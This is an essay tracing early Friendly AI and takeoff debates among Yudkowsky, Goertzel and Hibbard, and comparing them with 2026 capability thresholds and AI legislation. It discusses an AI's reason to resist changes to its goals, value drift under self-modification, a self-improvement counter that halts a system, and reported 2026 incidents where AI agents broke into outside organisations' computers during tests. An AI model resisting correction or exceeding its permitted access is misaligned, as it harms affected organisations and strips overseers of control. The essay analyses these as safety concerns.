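| Resist changes to its goals, and see a reason to | Goals that it treats as uncertain, with its programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones |
| Make decisions that depend on why those statements are good evidence | Some knowledge of the principles behind the programmers' moral judgements |
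| Suspect that its whole moral outlook is mistaken, in a way that could do harm | An understanding of how it got its goals, and of how errors along the way could have made them wrong |
| Understand its own architecture | The same understanding applied to the design of its goal system |
| Think with any real general intelligence | Well-understood moral principles and a tested ability to correct its own errors |

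The requirement about uncertain goals was meant to keep an AI open to correction. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist changes to it, since they will usually make the AI less likely to achieve the original goal. If the AI instead treats its goal as a best guess about what its programmers want, it has a reason to accept corrections. Yudkowsky suggested using typing errors to teach an AI that what a programmer types isn't always what the programmer means. For example, a programmer could type "You have been Fierndly" and then correct the spelling.

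Two months later, Yudkowsky added deadlines to his three stages of development. The AI needed a structurally complete safety design before it replaced the programmers' code with its own machine code, or before it showed much creativity in modelling itself. He thought programmers could build most of this structure into a fairly early system, although it wouldn't yet contain much real knowledge of human welfare. He said they should finish all the safety work by the time a hard takeoff began.

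Tying safeguards to abilities was sensible, since an infrahuman AI might acquire one of these abilities long before the others. But Yudkowsky's rule for companies works best in a slower takeoff, which he had told designers not to count on. A company can stay one step ahead only if its AI improves in steps that people can recognise and prepare for, and a takeoff in hours would go through several steps overnight. Yudkowsky admitted that a company in this position would have a lot of work to do before it was even nominally ready.

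### The improvements counter

He proposed a "controlled ascent" for a project whose safety work had fallen behind, which he summed up as "Slow down and ask for directions". The AI would hold off on further self-improvement while the programmers caught up.

In a primitive system, this could be an ordinary piece of code that counts the AI's changes to itself. Yudkowsky imagined a program much like Eurisko. Each time it creates or improves a heuristic, makes a useful adjustment or discovers something, the counter goes up by one. On a normal day it makes about 1,000 such changes. The programmers review its work and approve everything up to a given time, and only changes they haven't approved count towards the limits:

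- At 10,000 unreviewed changes, the system can send the programmers an early alert.
- At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself and calls them in.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The gap allows for automatic learning that may continue for a short time after the halt.

At the normal rate, the program would take 50 days to reach the halt. It would make only about 14,000 changes in two weeks without supervision, so programmers who went on holiday would at most receive an alert.

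Now suppose that the programmers approve everything and go home at six in the evening. The program makes 42 changes in the first hour, which is about the normal rate, but the number then doubles every hour:

| Hour | Changes in that hour | Total unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 672 | 1,302 |
| 8 | 5,376 | 10,710 |
| 10 | 21,504 | 42,966 |
| 11 | 43,008 | 85,974 |

The total after *n* hours is 42 × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1), so it passes 50,000 in the eleventh hour. If the changes within each hour are evenly spaced, the alert goes out shortly before two in the morning and the program stops improving itself at about ten past four. If the changes continued at that rate, it would shut down less than a minute and a half later.

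Yudkowsky insisted that the system check the total after every change, because a fast computer might make a great many changes in an hour. In this example, an hourly check would find the problem at five o'clock, when the program had already made almost 36,000 changes too many. If the number of changes doubled every minute instead, the halt would come after about ten minutes. The programmers would have only a little over two minutes' warning, so it is useful that the halt is automatic and doesn't depend on anyone waking up in time.

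He called this a makeshift safeguard and conceded several limits. The counter measures only how many changes the program makes, so it can miss a takeoff that comes from better changes. It also misses an AI that reaches general intelligence within the first 50,000 changes. Nearly every alert would be a false alarm, although he thought programmers would want to know about any sudden burst of changes anyway. Most importantly, the plain version suits only systems that don't yet understand their own code. A more mature AI would have to agree it had a good reason to stop.

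He wanted such an AI to have the pause as one of its own goals. The AI would believe that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it harmful. In his example, the AI normally assigns another step of long-term growth a desirability of +1,000, but this falls to −100 at 50,000 unreviewed changes and −10,000 at 51,000. Earlier improvements would keep their value, so the AI would have no reason to undo them.

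Yudkowsky recommended the counter for any recursively self-improving system, "even extremely primitive ones", whether or not anyone expected it to develop general intelligence. This proposal applied to systems further below human level than any of his others did. It is also among the easiest to defend, because it takes little work and doesn't require anyone to solve a research problem first. But it assumes that self-improvement consists of many small changes that a program can count. Developers in the 2020s adjusted billions of a network's internal settings at once during training, so they could have learned very little from a count of changes about how much more capable a model had become.

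He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" even during a controlled ascent. He thought the length of the delay would depend partly on whether the public was likely to panic. He wanted any project that found itself in a hard takeoff to call his institute's safety adviser, and the adviser to tell nobody else, not even him.

### Programs without autonomy

In May 2002, Goertzel wrote that the morality of the AI programs then in practical use was "not a serious issue" because they lacked autonomy. People operated them, and they affected the world only through what people did. If someone used one to do something immoral, the person who set it up was to blame.

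This criterion depends on whether a program can act without a person in between, so even a program that improves itself can be harmless in this respect. Eurisko designed fleets, but it couldn't enter a tournament by itself. A system that directly controls a city's traffic lights does act without a person in between, even if it never learns anything. Goertzel didn't discuss such cases, and he seems to have expected autonomy to arrive together with general intelligence at or above the human level. He thought a possible hard takeoff made the morality of such AI more urgent.

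He also doubted that a safety design would last. Yudkowsky's answer to this worry was that an AI whose highest goal is Friendliness will change itself in ways that keep it Friendly. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, described how this could go wrong:

1. The AI changes itself and intends to remain Friendly.
2. It makes a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly.
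3. It uses this poorer judgement to plan its next change.
4. Further errors add to the first, and the AI's idea of Friendliness moves away from what its programmers meant.

Some invented numbers show how much small errors could matter. If each change preserves 99.99% of the AI's accuracy in judging what is Friendly, the AI keeps about 90% of its original accuracy after 1,000 changes, a normal day in Yudkowsky's example, and less than 1% after 50,000. But if the AI also repairs a hundredth of the accumulated damage with each change, its accuracy settles at about 99% of the original.

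So the disagreement depends on whether the AI can repair this kind of damage, which is hard when the damage affects the judgement it would use to find the error. Yudkowsky's design addresses this by having the AI treat its programmers' statements as outside evidence. Goertzel similarly thought an AI might keep a human idea of Friendliness only if it spent its time among friendly people, since people who often talk to each other tend to keep the same concepts.

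He didn't think programmers could solve the problem by ordering the AI never to change its concept of Friendliness. In his system, a concept gets its meaning from its connections to many others, so the meaning could change as the rest of the AI's mind changed, even if the AI left the concept itself untouched. Goertzel estimated the chance of failure as "extremely high", and said Yudkowsky apparently thought it fairly low. He added that nobody had a scientific or mathematical way to decide between the two estimates.

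Goertzel thought abstract values were more likely to survive self-modification than a specific one such as being good to humans. He proposed building in values that a programmer could define mathematically, such as creating new patterns and preserving a variety of old ones. The AI would then learn to value life and happiness through experience. But values that last don't necessarily protect people, since an AI could keep creating new patterns without caring whether anyone survived. Goertzel thought his approach had a better chance of working but did not guarantee that it would.

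He also expected to understand these problems much better once there were "subhuman but still moderately intelligent" AIs to experiment with, a role for infrahuman systems that Yudkowsky's argument largely leaves out. He had already learned one small lesson from his own prototypes. An AI that cares about others can in theory work out that it should keep itself in working order, but his early systems needed this as a built-in goal because they had to treat running out of memory as bad without working out why. If his view is right, weak systems need safety work partly because people can learn from their failures at little risk.

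In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky later described something close to Goertzel's drift as the default outcome for a carelessly built AI. Such an AI first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may shift along the way. Once it is intelligent enough to change itself without error, its values stay fixed. He also wrote that his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years rather than a week or less. The risk of drift is a better reason for early safety work than the possibility of a takeoff in hours. If an AI's final values depend on changes it makes while it is still crude, that stage matters in slower takeoffs too, although people would have more time to notice and correct the drift.

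In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel reconstructed the institute's argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff, and that this would probably produce a superhuman AI that didn't keep people around. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he still didn't accept them.

### Narrow and general systems

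Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, wrote *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* about ten years after *Creating Friendly AI*. The paper divided AI research by how general the intended system was. They considered narrow AI, such as software that sorts mail or checks spelling, ethical to develop and no threat to humanity's existence, but thought research towards general AI was unethical unless careful safety design came first. They wanted expert boards to classify each project.

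Early transhumanist and singularity writers noted that all AI of the time was infrahuman in general intelligence, and that most work on machine ethics dealt with systems at or below human level. They thought superhuman AI mattered more, because an AI that reached human level would probably soon pass it, and methods that might be enough for weaker systems would then stop working. Law and trade can restrain an AI that needs people and fears punishment, but not one far more powerful than everyone else. They thought confining an AI to sealed hardware might reduce the risk while it was infrahuman, but only as a stopgap.

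They disagreed with Yudkowsky about how early a takeoff could begin. Human intelligence seemed to them the lowest level able to engineer a new kind of intelligence. If that is right, an infrahuman program such as Eurisko could never have taken off, and safety work on infrahuman systems mainly prepares for their successors. Much like Goertzel, they wanted to experiment with limited AI systems.

They reported arguments for and against the view that an AI's values would last. An AI has a reason to protect its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, but it can still make mistakes. They wanted each generation of a self-improving AI to prove that the next would be safe, for thousands of generations. A result in logic called Löb's theorem may prevent this. Roughly, it implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that everything it proves is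 true. An AI that reasons within such a system might therefore be unable to show that a successor using the same reasoning will reach only true conclusions about safety. They concluded that nobody yet knew how to prove that an AI would keep its goals. This supports Goertzel's doubt that anyone could guarantee it, but it doesn't show that the goals would change.

Their division between narrow and general AI is easy to apply to a spellchecker but harder to apply to Eurisko, which worked in several fields only after Lenat set up each one by hand. The systems of the 2020s would have tested such a board more seriously. Large language models are general in the range of tasks they can do, and companies were selling them while they were still infrahuman overall. By this standard, nearly all of the leading companies' main research would have needed review and restriction.

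### The thresholds of 2026

By 2026, the largest AI companies had their own rules requiring stronger safeguards once a model reached set levels of ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called "High" and "Critical". In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, as a precaution according to its system card. In September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers full access to the model's hacking abilities.

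Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 shows how much judgement such rules require. Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to do harm. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These rules resemble Yudkowsky's because they depend on particular abilities and apply to systems that are infrahuman overall. OpenAI also followed his advice to designers in February, when it assumed the more dangerous case before it had proof. But most of his triggers concerned how an AI might think about its own goals, such as whether it could see a reason to resist changes to them, while the thresholds that mattered most in 2026 concerned the damage an AI could do or help people do. OpenAI's framework also covers self-improvement, but the company hadn't announced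 that any model had reached its Critical level in that category. A model could therefore need strict safeguards because it was very good at hacking, even if it was nowhere near a takeoff.

In several incidents that year, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, although none of these agents had taken off. Yudkowsky was right that some infrahuman systems would need serious safety work, but he had expected the danger to come from what they might turn into. Goertzel's criterion fits these cases better, because the agents did harm by acting without a person in between, though he had expected such autonomy to come later, in AI that at least equalled humans. An improvements counter wouldn't have stopped these agents, because they could do this damage without changing themselves.

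## Soft takeoff and the case for regulation

AI was still improving slowly enough in 2026 that people had months to investigate that year's break-ins and propose laws in response. A takeoff that lasted an afternoon would leave no time for this. Early writers who expected such a fast takeoff therefore relied on the design of the AI, while those who expected a slow one could also consider laws, inspections and scientific review.

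The two sides clashed in May 2003 on SL4 and another mailing list, after Bill Hibbard criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI. Two weeks into the argument, Goertzel suggested, in a summary Hibbard quotes, that the two sides disagreed mainly about speed. Some people thought a hard takeoff, set off by a radical insight into AI design, was reasonably likely. Others expected people to approach true AI gradually, in which case government regulation and careful peer review might be relevant. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards for a soft takeoff, while much of the Institute's advice applied better to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff and didn't find that reassuring.

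### Hibbard's case

Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that the Singularity Institute had overlooked politics. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, but thought wealthy organisations would soon get hold of them. These organisations could read published research, hire the researchers or buy their work, and governments could seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Corporations would build their AIs to value profit, and governments would build theirs to value political or military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could make these owners protect everyone's interests, through an agency that monitored AI development and enforced rules.

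On 26 May he added an argument about timing, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Years or decades will pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because the machines will need a long time to learn.
2. The public will notice these machines, and science fiction has already prepared people to fear them.
3. Frightened voters will put pressure on politicians, who will no more leave AI unregulated than they leave nuclear power unregulated.
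4. A ban won't work, because people want the wealth that AI creates and outlaws would build it anyway.
5. So governments should allow AI but make its designers prove to inspectors that it is safe.

He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0", though he didn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

Hibbard thought regulation would be counterproductive while researchers' experiments were still nowhere near real intelligence, and that the political will for it would appear only after a breakthrough. His plan therefore depends completely on there being enough time between the first intelligent machine and a superhuman one. If the first intelligent machine became superhuman within a day, no regulator would exist yet. Hibbard accepted this, and remarked that people who expected such speed needn't worry about regulation because it would come too late.

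### The Institute's case

The Institute had published its view two years earlier, in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for expecting any rules Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable".

He thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to handle safety well. A review board could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and even then it might do more harm by imposing its ideas on the other projects.

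He also expected a committee to choose whatever sounded most plausible. Every proposal he had heard involved some "unbreakable" restraint, like science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. People who thought this way might remove the features that kept an AI open to correction because they saw them as loopholes.

Even a good theory would be hard to enforce. An inspector could perhaps check that a project had included a certain feature, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their moral judgements to the AI. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. Programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular.

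He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the subject, along with "selective support", which meant trying to speed up the technology one wanted to arrive first. He dismissed a ban as impossible because computers would keep improving, bringing AI within reach of uncooperative countries, then small groups, and finally a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone who thought humanity could give up AI should first get humanity to give up nuclear weapons.

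His point about enforcement is the strongest of these because it holds at any speed of takeoff. The claim about the brightest researchers is much weaker, and his own chapter gives a reason to doubt it. He pictured the intelligence needed to build AI as a line that slowly falls as computers improve. If the line has just come within reach, only the most able team can build an AI. But more computing power doesn't make safety easier, so a later team could be able to build an AI but not to make it safe. He thought careless projects might have an advantage if there were far more computing power than necessary. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred, which is a reason to want some control over who builds AI.

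Yudkowsky wanted any controlled ascent (his planned pause for safety work) to be short enough that a careless rival couldn't overtake the careful project. A law that slowed every leading project equally would allow a longer pause.

### Accident or conflict of interest

Yudkowsky answered the critique within a day, in a message that Hibbard keeps on his website. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that a company trying to build a profit-maximising AI wouldn't end up ruling everyone else, because anyone who thought in those terms wouldn't understand AI well enough to make it do what they wanted. In his view, people who fought over an AI's values were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

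Yudkowsky listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate with no hard takeoff, that people could reliably give an AI any values they liked, and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. He rejected all six. He said his concern was with AIs that "go FOOM", and that he might write off the social effects of other powerful programs as "ordinary politics".

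This partly supports Goertzel's summary, but speed was only one of the six assumptions. A slow takeoff gives inspectors time to learn, but if AI values are very hard to specify and inspectors can't read them in a design, inspection will be difficult even over thirty years.

Hibbard replied that he had never called safe AI easy or denied that AIs would evolve. He pointed out that government workers already inspected nuclear plants, and that doubts about safety had led Americans to stop building new ones. He also insisted that the conflict of interest was real, since an AI built for military victory might kill a great many people while doing what its owners wanted.

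Both dangers are possible, and how much each matters depends on how well owners can control their AI. The companies of 2026 could control theirs well enough to sell it, so it mattered whose interests it served. But the agents that broke into other organisations' computers were not carrying out their owners' plans, which is closer to the kind of accident Yudkowsky feared.

The argument also became personal. In another message on Hibbard's site, Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, a subscriber, complained in a message Hibbard also kept that most Americans barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard said this contempt for ordinary people reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Voters may well know too little to judge an AI design, but elected governments decide how safe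 aircraft have to be even though voters don't design them.

### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule for regulating AI, described in enough detail to enforce. He said every advocate of regulation had so far failed this challenge. Hibbard responded three days later by proposing that any machine that learns and can perform at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second must start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts in human behaviour would first train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its judgements would then serve as the AI's rewards.

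He suggested two ways to enforce this. Under the strict one, only a government project similar to the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under the milder one, the government would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they complied. In either case, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee reviews of the designs.

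The authorities would find illegal projects by watching computing power and expert designers. Hibbard noted that chip factories are far less widespread than chips. Manufacturers could build in a circuit that stopped powerful chips from working together in large clusters without an inspection certificate. He thought 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second would be plenty for anyone at home, so governments could also restrict the most powerful chips to inspected computer centres. Treaties and an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear energy, would extend the system abroad.

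Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this goal with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or with "quintillions" of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He wrote that the goal would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard replied that an intelligent AI would learn that human happiness comes from things such as family, freedom and meaningful work, much as a baby's simple pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

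Yudkowsky had the better argument. An AI can understand what makes people happy and still pursue only what its training rewarded, as a student can understand a subject and study only for the exam. Yudkowsky later used Hibbard's proposal as his main example in *Magical Categories*, and Hibbard went on to work on unintended AI behaviour, according to MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The exchange also supports the Institute's prediction about regulation, because Hibbard was a thoughtful advocate and still proposed a rule that governments could have enforced with possibly disastrous results.

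But the licences, inspectors and chip controls don't depend on that goal, and a government could use them to enforce a better rule. Their main weakness is the fixed threshold. By the mid-2020s a single high-end AI chip could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second, and many phones exceeded the 10<sup>12</sup> that Hibbard had allowed at home. He had listed "wild cards" that could upset his plan, such as a program that reached human level on only 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second.

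### Secret projects and other countries

Hibbard had already answered a list of objections on 26 May. One was that rules would slow the projects that obeyed them and let an unsafe outlaw finish first. He replied that outlaws would be slower still, because they would have to hide their computers, network use and staff. He added that large companies would cooperate if the government enforced the rules aggressively, and that the government might spend enormous sums on a safe AI of its own. In 2003 the federal budget was about $2.3 trillion, far more than any secret group could raise.

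This is Hibbard's best reply, provided that AI needs large machines. If Yudkowsky was right that a lone hacker would eventually be able to build an AI, inspectors would have little to find. Evidence from the 2020s favours Hibbard, since the leading models needed data centres that were hard to hide.

He also allowed that someone might hide the first intelligent machines, but not for long, because he expected them to appear in a wealthy and open society such as the United States, where whistleblowers would reveal them. If takeoff is fast, a few months of secrecy would be enough to defeat this argument, so it again relies on his estimate that takeoff would last years or decades.

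He had less to say about countries without regulation, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the remaining dictatorships would gradually disappear, that democracies would learn to cooperate, and that their greater wealth would let them reach a safe Singularity first. That hope looked unlikely to be fulfilled by 2026, when China was the United States' main rival in AI.

In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would enforce its design without them. Yudkowsky had in effect answered the second question in 2003, when he wrote that nobody could force an unwilling developer to create Friendly AI. The Institute could therefore only persuade other projects or finish before they did. Finishing first is a coherent plan if one small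 team can cause a hard takeoff, but it would help little in a takeoff that involves many companies over many years.

### Developing AI and its ethics together

Goertzel later looked for a course between regulation and a guaranteed design. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee how a superhuman AI would behave, or that governments would ban its development. They considered the chances of a ban both before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public that human-level AI is close.

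They argued that before such a moment, AI is too useful to ban, and no law could separate harmless narrow programs from steps towards general AI. They found the idea of a government limiting the IQ of video-game characters absurd. Afterwards, some countries would press ahead while others negotiated. AI research, unlike nuclear tests, isn't visible from abroad, so a country could break a treaty unnoticed. A failed ban might also leave the work to governments that cared less about safety.

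These arguments oppose a ban and apply less to the inspections Hibbard wanted. Goertzel and Pitt proposed measures that developers could take themselves. They wanted early self-improvement to go slowly, and the AI to have a strong built-in drive to consult people before it changed itself. They also wanted theories of AI ethics to advance alongside working systems, so that researchers could revise their ideas at each stage. A forum post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, credits them with the related hope that, in a long soft takeoff, early general AIs might help work out how to make later ones safe.

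They concluded that people should start serious work on AI sooner. The same ideas would take longer to develop on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, which would leave more time for work on ethics to keep up. The Institute had argued similarly in 2001 that Friendly AI should come soon after computers were powerful enough for it. Both arguments assume that progress in AI doesn't affect how fast computers improve. In the 2020s, early success in AI led companies to buy far more chips, so this progress used up some of the time that an early start was supposed to provide.

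### Could a hard takeoff be gentler?

Almost everyone in the 2003 argument assumed that a soft takeoff would be safer. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, questioned part of this assumption. He pointed out that takeoff speed refers to how fast the AI's intelligence changes, not how fast the world changes. A more intelligent AI would act with more information and skill. So if its designers had given it stable, correct values, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, in which clumsier AIs change society for years.

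Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2001 about the fear that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity. He thought this could happen only if the Singularity was slow, because a Friendly superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology wouldn't care how much money anyone had. On this view, a hard takeoff would remove Hibbard's worry about wealthy organisations, as long as the AI was Friendly.

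Sarma's argument depends on that condition. Suppose that a soft takeoff always causes some disruption but lets people correct a bad design, while a hard takeoff causes no disruption if the design is right and a catastrophe if it is wrong. If the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the disruption, the hard takeoff is the better choice only when people are more than 99.9% sure of the design. Sarma himself noted that a soft takeoff may leave room to intervene if the first systems have serious flaws. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a fast takeoff would be violent, but it is not a reason to prefer one until people know how to build a safe AI.

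### The predictions in 2026

Hibbard was right that the public would notice. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than superintelligence.

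Hibbard was also partly right that democracies would regulate AI before the Singularity. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. *United States*, Tam's summary for the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists a California law in force since January 2026 that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028. Connecticut protects whistleblowers, whom Hibbard had relied on to expose secret projects.

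The federal government did much less than he predicted. The accord that Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). This is closer to the informal pressure the Institute preferred in 2001, although Yudkowsky wanted that pressure to come from people with a workable theory of safety.

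Later events undermined the Institute's trust in the most able researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the best AI researchers in the world, yet the companies' agents still broke into other organisations' systems. The companies' leaders didn't think ability was enough either. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreed pace across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators resemble the inspectors Hibbard wanted in every design team, but his would have been backed by law.

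Yudkowsky had changed his position by then. In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments tracking the chips. His proposal is stricter than Hibbard's but relies on much the same means of enforcement.

The bills before Congress partly support the Institute's old doubts about unworkable rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Two members of the House introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and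 only incidents outside structured tests. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The bill would also not cover a company that kept a self-improving AI for its own research, where a takeoff seems most likely to start.

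The bill avoids the problem Goertzel and Pitt raised about separating narrow from general AI, because it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. This works as long as the most dangerous systems are also the most expensive. As computers get cheaper, developers will be able to build equally capable systems for less than the limit, much as Yudkowsky's falling line suggests.

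Inspections may also reveal less as models become more powerful. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that such models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they do what they do. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that officials can't judge an AI's safety simply by reading its design. The evidence on chips is mixed. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, as Hibbard might have advised, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions allegations that a data-centre company in Singapore helped supply restricted chips to China.

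None of the federal bills had become law by early December. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, may pass some of them, but Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. So far, Goertzel and Pitt have been right that no major country would ban advanced AI development.

Whether these laws come in time depends on how fast AI advances, the same question that divided people in 2003. The first audits in Illinois are due in 2028. That is early if human-level AI arrives around 2050, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but too late if AI can improve itself without people by the end of 2027.
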